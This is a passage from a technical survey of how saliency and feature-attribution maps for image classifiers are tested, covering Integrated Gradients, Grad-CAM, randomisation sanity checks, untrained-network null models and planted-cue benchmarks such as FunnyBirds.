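Gradient times input multiplies this rate by the pixel's own value, giving $x_i G_i$. Integrated Gradients averages the rate along a straight path from a baseline picture $\bar{x}$ to the photograph, then multiplies it by the distance the pixel has moved:

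$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c\big(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x})\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

A made-up classifier of two-pixel images shows how far these scores can differ. Its logit is $3x_1 + \min(2x_2, 1)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the pixel values, from 0 for black to 1 for white. In an image with $x_1 = 0.1$ and $x_2 = 1$, the logit is 0.3 + 1 = 1.3.

| Map | Dim pixel | White pixel | What the score means |
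|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 0 | Effect of a tiny change, per unit of brightness |
| Gradient times input | 0.3 | 0 | That effect, extended in a straight line to black |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 0.3 | 1 | Share of the difference from a black picture |
| Integrated Gradients, grey baseline (0.5) | −1.2 | 0 | Share of the difference from a grey picture |

The white pixel has a gradient of zero because its effect has levelled off, although turning it black would lower the logit by 1. Integrated Gradients detects this effect, but only with the black baseline. With the grey baseline, the dim pixel counts as evidence against the class instead of for it. Any pixel that matches the baseline scores zero, so a dog's pure black nose gets no attribution in a map with a black baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) includes the baseline among the hidden choices behind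 common failures and argues that readers can't interpret a map without knowing such choices.

Grad-CAM works on the channels of a late layer. It averages the gradient over all $N$ positions to get one weight per channel, adds up the weighted activations at each position $p$, and replaces negative totals with zero:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p}\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial h_{pk}}, \qquad M_p = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k h_{pk}\Big)$$

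In a network that ends by averaging positions and applying one set of weights, the gradient of class $c$'s score with respect to channel $k$ is $w_{ck}/N$ at each of the $N$ positions. Grad-CAM at the last layer is then exactly the direct support from each position, with negative values set to zero, and it has the same limits. In a transformer that classifies from its class token alone, the same calculation on the last layer's patch tokens gives a blank map.

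### Dropping weak units on the way back

A plain gradient map is often a scatter of bright dots. Kim and colleagues compared activations at object and background positions in CIFAR-10 pictures and attributed the dots to irrelevant features that the network doesn't filter out. They also trained a network on pictures with random noise in the top left corner and found that its gradient maps marked the corner. They called such maps untruthful, but the experiment doesn't establish that, because the network may have responded to the noise even though it carried no information about the label. If so, the maps were correct to mark the corner.

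Their solution, Rectified Gradient (RectGrad), changes the backward pass. In that pass, each unit receives a signal $R_i$ from the layers above, and a rule determines whether the signal continues towards the pixels. In the table, $a_i$ is the unit's activation and $z_i$ is its total input before the network replaces negative values with zero.

| Method | Signal that continues past unit $i$ |
|---|---|
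| Plain gradient | $R_i$ if $a_i > 0$, otherwise nothing |
| Guided backpropagation | $R_i$ if $a_i > 0$ and $R_i > 0$, otherwise nothing |
| RectGrad | $R_i$ if $a_i R_i > \tau$, otherwise nothing |
| Soft pullback | A fraction of $R_i$, such as $\Phi(z_i/\sigma)$ |

RectGrad ranks units by activation times gradient, so it filters out units that are strongly active but have no influence on the output. The threshold $\tau$ is a percentile of these products in each layer. For photographs of a cabbage butterfly, the maps hardly changed between the 20th and 80th percentiles, probably because most of the products were zero. Between the 80th and 90th, they showed the butterfly along with flowers or grass, and above the 95th, they showed mainly the spots on its wings. The network and its output didn't change, so the choice of percentile alone determined whether the flowers seemed to matter.

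*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) introduced soft pullbacks, which let weak units back in. Under a cumulative normal distribution with $\sigma = 1$, a unit with a total of −0.1 passes on 46% of the signal, where the plain gradient would pass on none. The rationale is that a slightly different photograph might have switched the unit on. Replacing gradients with pullbacks improved scores in 46 of 60 comparisons across three networks and five measures of map quality. But Kim and colleagues also reported better maps after dropping weak units, so better-looking or better-scoring maps can't settle whether weak units matter.

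Neither method intervenes on the network. Suppose a pixel of brightness $x$ feeds two units, each with activation $x$. One unit adds $x$ to the "dog" logit and the other subtracts $x$, so the pixel has no effect on the logit and its gradient is 1 − 1 = 0. Guided backpropagation blocks the negative signal and scores the pixel 1, which is the gradient of the network without the second unit. In a feature-removal test, we would run the network without that unit, and the logit would rise from 0 to $x$. In a deeper network, removing the unit could also switch later units on or off, which a backward pass through the original activations can't show.

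Satkiewicz and colleagues also added the pullback map to the photograph and recalculated the map, repeating this up to ten times. When the target class was "ostrich", ostrich-like necks, eyes and beaks appeared in random photographs that contained no ostriches. This is good evidence that the maps reflect what the network associates with the class. It also means that an ostrich-like pattern in such a map isn't evidence that the original photograph supported "ostrich".

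Some modified rules produce almost the same map whatever the class. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, explain why this happens to rules that pass back only positive shares. Suppose each unit sends 60% of its signal to one of two units below and 40% to the other, with the proportions mirrored for its neighbour. Signals that start as (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog" become (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) after one layer. After five layers, both are (0.500, 0.500) to three decimal places. When one such rule was applied to the network VGG-16, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same picture were almost identical. Of the eight modified-rule methods that Sixt and colleagues analysed, only DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative shares mix, depended properly on the later layers. RectGrad and guided backpropagation also failed, but for a different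 reason.

Kim and colleagues had reported that RectGrad maps do depend on the class. Their evidence was that the maps changed when they altered pictures slightly to change the network's prediction. But altering a picture also changes the activations, so the maps could have changed even if RectGrad did not depend on the last layer.

### Randomising the parameters and the labels

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two controls. In the parameter test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random values, either cumulatively from the last layer to the first or one layer at a time, and recomputed the map. A map that stays the same can't depend on what the network learned in the randomised layers. In the label test, they trained a network on pictures with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

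Adebayo and colleagues ran the parameter test on Inception v3 with ImageNet photographs and on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. They also used the smaller networks for the label test. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed as they should. Guided backpropagation, and its combination with Grad-CAM, hardly changed in the parameter test even when every layer was random. The maps from these two methods looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp transitions in a picture without using a classifier. Adebayo and colleagues showed that even a single random convolutional layer can produce such maps, because its units switch on and off in different patterns along an edge.

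In maps from gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after many layers had been randomized, but the signs of the scores were scrambled. The absolute values of the scores still correlated with the originals, while the correlation between signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as randomization began. Both methods multiply by the pixel values, so the image remains visible in the map whatever the gradient is.

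### The dispute over the tests

The first objection concerned those signs. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, recount a reply by Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, who found that the method passes if the comparison keeps the signs. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found a signed correlation near zero once the last layer was random. This answers the numerical criticism, but a person looking at unsigned maps could still mistake one from a random network for a real explanation.

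Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the choice of task. When a picture shows one digit on a blank background, a good map highlights the digit, but a random network's map might too, because nothing else is there. They built tasks where the right answer differs from the obvious object. In one, each picture paired an object from one group of classes, such as an espresso, with an object from another, such as a baboon, and only the first group determined the label. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random one.

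So guided backpropagation can depend on training. But Yona and Greenfeld designed the tasks so that even the early layers would differ between a trained and a random network. A method that didn't depend on the last layer at all could still pass, so this result doesn't contradict the finding of Sixt and colleagues.

Binder and colleagues raised two deeper problems. The first is that a method that outputs random numbers would get an excellent score, because the usual measure of similarity between maps depends on their covariance, which is zero on average for unrelated noise. Plain gradients are noisy, and some of their success may come from this. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) describes a later version of the test that measures how much more disordered the map becomes when the network is randomized, instead of comparing maps. Pure noise should show no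 increase in disorder.

The other problem is that randomising the top of a network leaves much of its behaviour unchanged. When Binder and colleagues reset one layer of a ResNet-34, the thousand logits stayed strongly correlated with the originals because the network's skip connections carry information around the layer, so an accurate map should barely change. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) argues more generally that the explanation isn't necessarily at fault if the randomised model still makes meaningful predictions.

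Even when the weights do change the output, strong activations tend to dominate it. Binder and colleagues prove this for random weights drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. Take $n_L$ large activations and $n_S$ small ones, where each large one is $K$ times as strong as each small one. If the large ones' total contribution is positive, the chance that the small ones' total exceeds it is

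$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(K\sqrt{\frac{n_L}{n_S}}\right)$$

With equal numbers of small and large activations and $K = 5$, this is about 6%. With a hundred small activations for every large one, it rises to 35%. Maps from before and after randomisation can therefore agree on where the strong activations are even when the method is not at fault.

Binder and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which both fail the parameter test, did better than gradient methods in a deletion test with blurred patches. Binder and several co-authors helped invent LRP, and deletion scores have their own biases, so this result doesn't show that either method is reliable. They reasonably advise using the parameter test to check whether a map responds to the network at all, but not to rank methods by how much their maps change.

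### Maps for the top two classes

A map can depend on the network and still look much the same for "dog" as for "wolf". Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, tested for this by making maps for a classifier's two top-ranked classes on the same photograph. They took the top 5% of pixels in each map and calculated the share that appeared in both. A method passed if the median overlap was significantly below 50%. They drew random samples of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and used those that the classifier had labelled correctly.

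The table shows four of the six methods. Ablation-CAM weights each channel by how much the class score falls when the channel is set to zero. Score-CAM weights each channel by the score of a picture masked with that channel's activation map. CASE, which Williamson and colleagues propose, removes the direction that the gradient shares with commonly confused classes.

| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet, last convolution | DenseNet, last normalisation | ResNet | VGG |
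|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | fail | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Ablation-CAM | fail | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Score-CAM | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| CASE | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |

Ablation-CAM's failures show that intervening on the network doesn't guarantee a class-specific map. The intervention sets each channel's weight, but the channels' activation maps determine which regions the map highlights.

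The choice of layer made a large difference in DenseNet. Williamson and colleagues suggest that its last convolution has a few highly selective channels. That layer supplies only 32 of the 1,920 channels that feed the classifier's final weights. A map based on it therefore leaves out most of the direct support for the prediction, so passing the test at that layer is only weak evidence that the map is sound.

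A map that fails isn't always wrong either. The two classes are often similar, such as "green lizard" and "American chameleon", and the same head may support both. Suppose the dog's head adds 3 to "dog" and 2.5 to "wolf", while the collar adds 1 to "dog" and nothing to "wolf". Correct maps for both classes peak at the head. A map of the margin, which shows what favors "dog" over "wolf", instead gives the head 0.5 and the collar 1. A pass can be just as uninformative, since two random selections of 5% of the pixels overlap by only 5% on average.

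### Untrained networks as a null model

In 2009, researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. They found "active" brain regions because the standard analysis of the time tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, because many of its methods return plausible explanations for networks that have learned nothing.

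The paper's own experiments use language models. In one, small classifiers learned to use the activations of BERT, a trained language model, to predict whether a film review was positive. They did far better than guessing at every layer, but they weren't significantly better at any layer than classifiers given activations from 100 randomly initialised copies of BERT. Much of the information was already in the words, and even random layers preserved it. The paper also cites work by Heap and co-authors in which sparse autoencoders found seemingly interpretable features in untrained transformers. An experimenter who finds a "snout" feature in an image classifier should therefore check that an untrained copy doesn't have a similar one.

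The proposed remedy is a statistical test. Choose a number $T$ that measures the claimed finding, calculate it for the trained network, and repeat the whole analysis on $B$ random networks of the same design. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{trained}}\}}{B + 1}$$

If 4 of 99 random networks match or beat the trained one, $p$ is 0.05. The test needs at least 20 random networks to get below that level, since the smallest possible $p$ with 20 is 1/21, or 0.048. Using networks with only one block reset, or partly trained copies, tests a narrower claim than using fully random networks.

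### The same controls for occlusion

*Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) argues that occlusion and similar methods pass the randomisation tests in principle, because they use only the network's output, which randomisation ruins. But a randomised network's output can still change when a grey square covers part of the picture. If a dark dog stands on a pale lawn, covering the dog changes more pixel values than covering the lawn, and an untrained network may well respond more strongly too. The map could then outline the dog even though the network has learned nothing about dogs.

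Researchers have run the parameter test on several relatives of occlusion:

- *Explanation of Face Recognition via Saliency Maps* (2023) used random masks to explain face matching. The maps turned to nonsense when the network had weights from an unrelated task.
- *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) also used random masks, to explain why a network places two inputs close together. The structure in its maps disappeared as soon as one layer was random.
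- Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, tested learned masks and reported that they passed. The network that drew the masks also used the classifier's activations, so this isn't a test of occlusion alone.

Jain and colleagues used the same kind of control when they compared the ResNet's LIME maps with maps made for another network, and the ResNet's own maps did no better. None of these studies tested the plain sliding square, so they don't show how it would perform.

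For occlusion, a suitable $T$ for such a test is the drop in the "dog" logit when the head is covered minus the average drop elsewhere, divided by the spread of drops across the map. The division matters because random networks may produce logits on a very different scale. The experimenter should choose the head before seeing the map. If the choice comes afterwards, the fair comparison is with the largest drop anywhere in each random network's map, since the highest of 2,401 positions will stand out by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests a different $T$ for saliency maps in general, the correlation between a map's scores and the real effects of interventions, but occlusion scores are those effects, so the correlation is perfect even in a random network.

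Methods that use random masks also need a baseline for how much their maps vary between runs. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) ran RISE three times on the same picture and network, and for some pictures the maps still differed after 32,768 masks. A difference between trained and random networks means little unless it exceeds this variation. The class test needs almost no extra computation, because every run with a region hidden already produces the logits for all classes.

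### The same controls for feature removal

For feature removal, the most useful null keeps the activations and randomises the weights above them. Binder and colleagues' formula suggests that the label will often survive anyway. The earlier region has one activation of 4 and forty of 0.2, and we can use random weights to turn these into a margin between two classes. Here $K$ is 20, and the formula gives 9.7%, which is also the chance that removing the forty weak activations reverses the sign of the margin. The label therefore survives about 90% of the time with random weights. With a thousand classes it would survive less often, because more classes could overtake the top one, but the experimenter can measure the rate directly.

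If a trained network keeps its label after losing its weakest features, that is evidence about learning only if the network does better than this. The share of the margin that remains is a more sensitive choice of $T$ than the label. Suppose the trained network keeps 85% of its margin. If most networks with random upper layers keep about as much, the result reflects the sizes of the activations. If they usually keep far less, the learned weights must favour the strong features.

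A second null randomises the whole network and ranks the activations afresh, to check whether the strong features depend on training. A third uses a network trained on shuffled labels. Such a network may still give the same answer on a memorised photograph after its weak features are removed, so an unchanged answer alone can't show that the strong features represent anything general about dogs.

The class test also applies here. After each removal, the experimenter can compare how much direct support the remaining features in each region give to the top two classes. If the strong features in the region of the animal's head support "dog" and "wolf" equally, they explain why the classifier chose an animal of that kind, but not why it chose "dog". Ablation-CAM's results are the closest evidence from the studies above, but they concern maps built by removing single channels. Neither these results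 nor the randomisation experiments test the removal of many weak activations at once.

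## Tests where the right answer is known in advance

A map can depend on the trained network and on the class and still be wrong about which parts of a photograph mattered. Checking it requires knowing what the network used, which nobody knows for an ordinary classifier. Many comparisons rely on human judgement instead. For example, Li, Bai and colleagues (2020) include the pointing game in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*. In this test, a map scores a hit if its highest-scoring pixel lies on the labelled object. They acknowledge that the test assumes a well-trained classifier decides by features of the object itself.

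Under that assumption, a wrong map can score better than a correct one. If a classifier labels the dog photograph by its grass, a correct map marks the grass and is counted as a miss. A method that outlines the most prominent object in any picture scores a hit without using the classifier. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, imagine a cancer centre that adds a small timestamp to its X-rays. A doctor and a network may both diagnose cancer correctly, the doctor from the tissue and the network from the timestamp. A map that marked the tissue would look convincing but be wrong about the network. Agreement with people therefore shows only that a map is plausible. It is least reliable as a test when the classifier uses something nobody expected, and maps are often made to find such cases.

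### Planting a cue

Experimenters can try to control the right answer by putting a cue into the training pictures, but the network may not use that cue. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built an early test collection by combining objects with scenes. Zhou and colleagues object that when two features predict the label, a network may use only one, and the experimenter can't tell which. They checked another collection, in which dogs and birds each had their own kind of background. A network trained on it was accurate with the animal alone, with the background alone and with both, so the experimenters could not say that a correct map should mark the background.

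They solve this by scrambling the labels first. With two classes, they keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, then add the cue according to the new label. A network that ignores the cue has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. With $r = 0.5$, the label doesn't depend on the bird in the picture. The chance of getting 95% of 200 test pictures right without the cue is then about $10^{-44}$, so a network that accurate must be using the cue.

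Zhou and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-34 networks on pairs of similar bird species. The cue was a watermark, or a blur, noise or a change of brightness or hue in part of the picture. In 70% of the runs the network passed 95% accuracy. For these networks, they measured the share of a map's scores $s_i$ that fell in the region $F$ where the cue could appear:

$$\text{Attr}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|}$$

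The region counts even in pictures without the cue, since its absence is also evidence. A perfect map would score close to 1, and a random one would score the region's share of the picture. None of the five methods tested (plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently scored close to 1. SHAP did best, with 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the picture on average. Some of the other 31% may be correct, because a network can respond slightly to an uninformative feather without changing its answer. But the maps also highlighted the watermark region more reliably when a watermark was present than when it was absent, so they could mislead people about why a picture was in the unmarked class.

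When $r$ is above 0.5, the birds become informative again and the right answer is a range. The Shapley value for accuracy gives the cue at least $1.5 - r$ of the credit in a perfect classifier, or 70% when $r$ is 0.8. SHAP is designed to estimate Shapley values, but only its scores for watermarks fell as $r$ rose, as all of them should have.

In these tests the experimenter knows where to look, but *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when the auditor doesn't. The team, three of whom had helped devise the randomisation tests, planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs. To check whether a network relied on the cue, they added it to pictures the network had put in other classes. They counted the network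 as relying on the cue if it moved more than 85% of those pictures to the cue's class, and as ignoring it if it moved fewer than 10%.

They then compared each map with an ideal map that marked only the cue, using a measure of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images. The table gives the average similarity for dog photographs with the tag.

| Method | Network that relies on the tag | Network that ignores the tag |
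|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag, but they highlighted it nearly as well for a network that didn't use it. The gap was wider on the hand X-rays, where Integrated Gradients scored 0.67 and 0.46. All four methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the experimenters knew about it.

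An auditor who doesn't suspect a tag may only inspect pictures without one. On such pictures, the similarity between the two networks' maps ranged from 0.32 to 0.42 for the first three methods. These figures indicate mostly weak similarity by Adebayo and colleagues' own rule of thumb, so the maps did differ, although the researchers conclude that the maps gave no warning. The difference is of little use to a real auditor, because it doesn't point to a tag and the auditor has no clean network for comparison.

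They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). With no explanation, the median rating for a classifier that relied on a planted cue was 4. With SmoothGrad it was 3, whether or not participants knew that such cues were possible. The median was as low as 2 only for participants who had been warned about such cues and used TCAV, which tests a network for concepts the user names in advance. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanation methods may reveal cues nobody has named.

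Neither planted-cue study tested sliding-patch occlusion. But Adebayo and colleagues used a similar method to establish which networks relied on the cue. They added something to the picture and checked whether the label changed. They treated the results as the right answer and judged the maps against them.

### Removable parts and disconnected regions

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, rendered their own images so that removing a part would leave no hole to fill. Their cartoon birds have a beak, eyes, wings, feet and a tail, and each of the 50 species combines different versions of these parts. To remove a beak, they rendered the same scene without it. They also removed random parts from half of the training images and labelled each of these with every species that its remaining parts fitted, so the networks were trained on incomplete birds too.

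The reference for a part's importance is the drop in the logit when that part is removed. This is occlusion with an ideal fill, so the benchmark relies on the assumption that removal effects are the right thing to measure and can't test it. One measure is the rank correlation $\rho$ between a method's scores for the five parts and the corresponding logit drops, rescaled to $(1+\rho)/2$ so that 0.5 means no correlation. Other measures check whether the parts a method marks are enough for the classifier to give the same label, whether removing them changes the label, and whether maps for different species mark different parts. Each cell in the table gives the overall score first and the rescaled correlation second.

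| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.85 / 0.67 | 0.81 / 0.59 | 0.82 / 0.65 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.86 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.55 | 0.66 / 0.70 |
| RISE | 0.78 / 0.73 | 0.62 / 0.56 | 0.77 / 0.79 |

BagNet, with its own patch scores as the map, had the highest overall score of the 24 combinations of network and method, at 0.90. The next best scored 0.86, which is a small difference given that retraining a network could change the overall score by up to 0.039.

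BagNet's rescaled correlation was only 0.76, which corresponds to an average $\rho$ of 0.52. Its maps can't be wrong about direct support, but they can still rank the parts differently from the removal effects, because a patch centred just outside the tail still contains some of it, and whatever appears behind a missing tail has its own scores. Hesse and colleagues also point out that measuring a single drop per part treats the parts as if the network processed them separately, which it may not do.

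In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) arranged four ImageNet photographs in a 2 × 2 grid and modified a VGG11 or ResNet18 network to process them separately. Each photograph passed through the convolutional layers on its own and had its own final classification step. The score for the class in the top left therefore depends only on that photograph, and any importance a map gives to the other three is an error. The bottom right held another photograph of the same class, to test whether a method would wrongly mark it as important. They scored each method by the share of positive importance it placed in the top-left quarter, so an even spread would get 0.25.

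Sliding-patch occlusion did well because covering a disconnected photograph does not change the output. Its errors came from patches that straddled the border between two photographs. Gradient methods were nearly perfect, since the gradient across a cut connection is exactly zero. RISE did poorly because its random masks hide pieces of several photographs at once, and it spreads the credit across pixels that share a mask. Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM marked both photographs of the repeated class. Grad-CAM and RISE had done fairly well on most of the measures used by Li and colleagues, so those measures evidently did not detect these errors.

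This test is easy to pass. Guided backpropagation passed too, although its maps hardly changed when the network's weights were randomised. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't show whether a method marks the right places within the correct photograph. When they restored the connections, so that all four photographs could affect every class, gradient maps of the input pixels put positive scores on the wrong photographs almost as often as on the right one. That result is harder to interpret, because a dog in one corner can really contribute to the score for a different breed in another.

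Grad-CAM fails here because it gives each channel one weight for the whole picture, so a "snout" channel that matters in the top left counts just as much in the bottom right. The error should carry over only where the same feature counts differently at different positions. This is not the case in the last layer of an ordinary network that averages over positions.

### Scores that split exactly over the picture

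A BagNet's patch scores show exactly how much each patch of any photograph contributed to the classifier's output, without a change to the data or the network's connections. They don't show which pixels within a 33 × 33 patch produced its score.

*Seeing Why* (Tongloy and Jomtarak, 2026) assigns evidence to single pixels in image classifiers designed for lenses or quantum chips. These classifiers encode pixels as amplitudes, for example of light waves, and every step before the detector is linear. The detector measures squared amplitudes, so a class's score is a sum of terms that each involve one pixel or a pair. A pixel's evidence for a class is its own term plus half of each pair term that includes it. These amounts add up exactly to the class's probability minus the probability an uninformative input would give it, which is about a tenth with ten classes.

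To see how this relates to occlusion, suppose a picture has two regions. Each adds 1 to the score by itself, and having both adds another 4, for a total of 6.

| | Head | Body | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop when hidden | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Score when kept alone | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Exact evidence | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Occlusion counts the full pair term for each region, while a test that keeps only one region leaves it out. A region's exact evidence is the average of these two scores, which is also its Shapley value. For one pixel among a thousand, the pixel's own term is usually tiny, so the occlusion drop is close to twice the exact evidence, and both measures rank pixels almost identically.

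Tongloy and Jomtarak tested the rankings on 300 photographs of ten classes, such as leopards and sailing boats. A simulated optical classifier got 73.0% of them right. After they replaced the top-ranked 5% of pixels with the picture's average colour, accuracy depended strongly on the ranking:

| Ranking | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Exact evidence | 8.7 |
| Gradient times input | 9.0 |
| Occlusion of single pixels | 9.3 |
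| Strength of the pixel's light alone | 55.0 |
| Plain gradient | 65.0 |
| Random | 70.6 |

Occlusion matched the exact evidence but needed 1,024 extra runs per picture, one for each pixel. Computing the exact evidence takes only one forward and one backward pass. Plain gradients did badly because they leave out each pixel's amplitude.

This is good support for occlusion in an easy case. The result comes from one trained model, and the test deletes pixels by setting them to the same zero point from which the evidence is measured, as the paper acknowledges. The classifier also has only pairwise interactions, whereas a deep network can have late features that level off. Its simplicity lowers its accuracy, which averages 72.3% over three training runs, compared with 85.4% for a small convolutional network.

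Even an exact map can be hard to use. Maps from networks trained from different random starts matched poorly pixel by pixel, but were much more alike when summed over 16-pixel blocks (a median correlation of 0.89 for the optical version). The encoding also stores each picture's average colours separately, and the evidence from them has no location in the picture. In 26% of the pictures, this evidence was larger than the class's entire net evidence.

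The maps did reveal a cue that nobody had planted. In one model, evidence for "leopard" ran along the top edge of the picture, because the leopard photographs had a dark frame. For the median leopard picture, 89% of the net evidence lay in a two-pixel border that covers 23% of the area. Replacing the border with the average colour confirmed the cue, reducing accuracy on leopards to 10% and overall accuracy from 62% to 47%. Participants in Adebayo and colleagues' study failed to make this kind of discovery, though evidence along the edge of a picture is unusually easy to notice.

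### The bird-classifier audit

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) applied exact tracing to real photographs in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*. They studied classifiers that score 112 concepts, such as "curved beak", and then use the scores to predict one of 200 bird species. In one model, built on a BagNet, each concept score is the best match among 33 × 33 patches, so it traces back to a single patch.

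Those patches were often not near the body part named in the concept. For concepts about the head, the patch was near the right place 80% of the time, but for concepts about the body, only 18%. The model frequently used the head to predict features of the wings or tail. In training, every photograph of a species had the same concept labels, so any clue to the species also predicted all of its labels, and the head is the best clue. With labels made for each photograph separately, the figures were 59% for the head and 46% for the body. A person checking a map for "brown wing" might reject it for marking the head, even though the map correctly showed what the model used.

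Saralajew and colleagues then blurred the part that each concept describes. They compared this model with a concept embedding model, which also passes hidden information about each concept to the species prediction.

| | BagNet-based model | Concept embedding model |
|---|---|---|
| Range of the concept score | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Drop when the matching part is blurred | 0.437 | 0.034 |
| Excess over a random area | 0.355 | 0.017 |
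| Excess over an unrelated part | 0.153 | 0.003 |
| Species prediction changed | 29.1% | 19.4% |

The two drops are on different scales and come from different networks, so only comparisons within each column are useful. In the BagNet-based model, blurring an unrelated part lowered the score about two thirds as much as blurring the right one, which fits the model's reliance on the head. In the other model, blurring the matching part had nearly the same effect on the concept score as blurring an unrelated one, yet the species prediction changed in nearly a fifth of cases. Blurring any part of a bird might cause some of these changes. But the concept scores alone recovered the species less often than the full model did (69.7% against 76.9%), so part of the evidence clearly bypassed them.

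The same could happen in a feature-removal test. If a "beak" feature stays strong when the beak is hidden, the beak may still have affected the class through other features, and only the class score can show whether it did.

### Weak features and ordinary classifiers

None of these studies tested the removal of weak activations. The closest is Rao and colleagues' result for Ablation-CAM. This method removes whole channels but then assigns each channel's effect to every place where that channel is active, including the disconnected photograph.

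The arithmetic suggests that a feature-removal test would fail on the same grid if it only reported where strong activations remain. Both dogs would strongly activate similar features for snouts and ears, so the test would mark both. A version that calculates direct support would give the disconnected dog exactly zero, because its activations have no connection to the logit.

Planted cues could address the harder question of whether weak activations carry evidence. An experimenter could train a network with $r = 0.5$ and a faint watermark as the only cue, then remove the weakest 90% of activations in one layer. If accuracy fell from 95% to 50%, and removing the same number at random lowered it much less, the weak activations would probably carry the evidence. If accuracy did not fall, the remaining direct support should lie at the watermark, at least in a network that mixes little information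 between positions. Repeating the test with bolder watermarks would show whether the answer depends on the cue's visibility.

It is uncertain how far results from constructed test cases apply to ordinary classifiers. *AttributionLab* (2023), which uses a fully synthetic test bed, concedes that such settings may look primitive compared with real data and networks, and recommends them as a laboratory check before a method is used in practice. Hesse and colleagues tried more realistic backgrounds and textures for their birds and found that the results hardly changed. But with the same birds, the methods ranked differently on different networks. Grad-CAM was level with Integrated Gradients on VGG16 and well behind it on ResNet-50. Since changing the network changed the ranking, the ranking is unlikely to hold when cartoon birds are replaced with ImageNet images.

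Networks for which the right answer is known exactly also lack some of what makes ordinary networks hard to explain. When Saralajew and colleagues replaced a ResNet-50 with a BagNet, the species accuracy they could recover from the concept scores fell from 72% to 43%. Most of the drop seems to come from losing information that the ResNet combines across distant parts of the picture. Combining information in this way is also what makes a feature's location differ from its source.

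When the right answer is known in advance, a method's failures are generally more informative than its successes. If a method misses the only useful cue in a two-class problem, there is little reason to trust it on a photograph with many cues. A success shows that the method can work when the evidence is in one place, but in an ordinary photograph an animal's head, body and collar may each be enough for the classifier to assign the label.

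Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before explaining any classifier that matters, which means training models that are certain to use a known feature and checking that the chosen method finds it. The result is more relevant to the classifier in question if the dry run uses the same architecture, kind of photographs and fill. To test the method on redundant evidence, the experimenter could plant two cues that each predict the label perfectly, and use pictures with only one of them to check whether the network had learned both.
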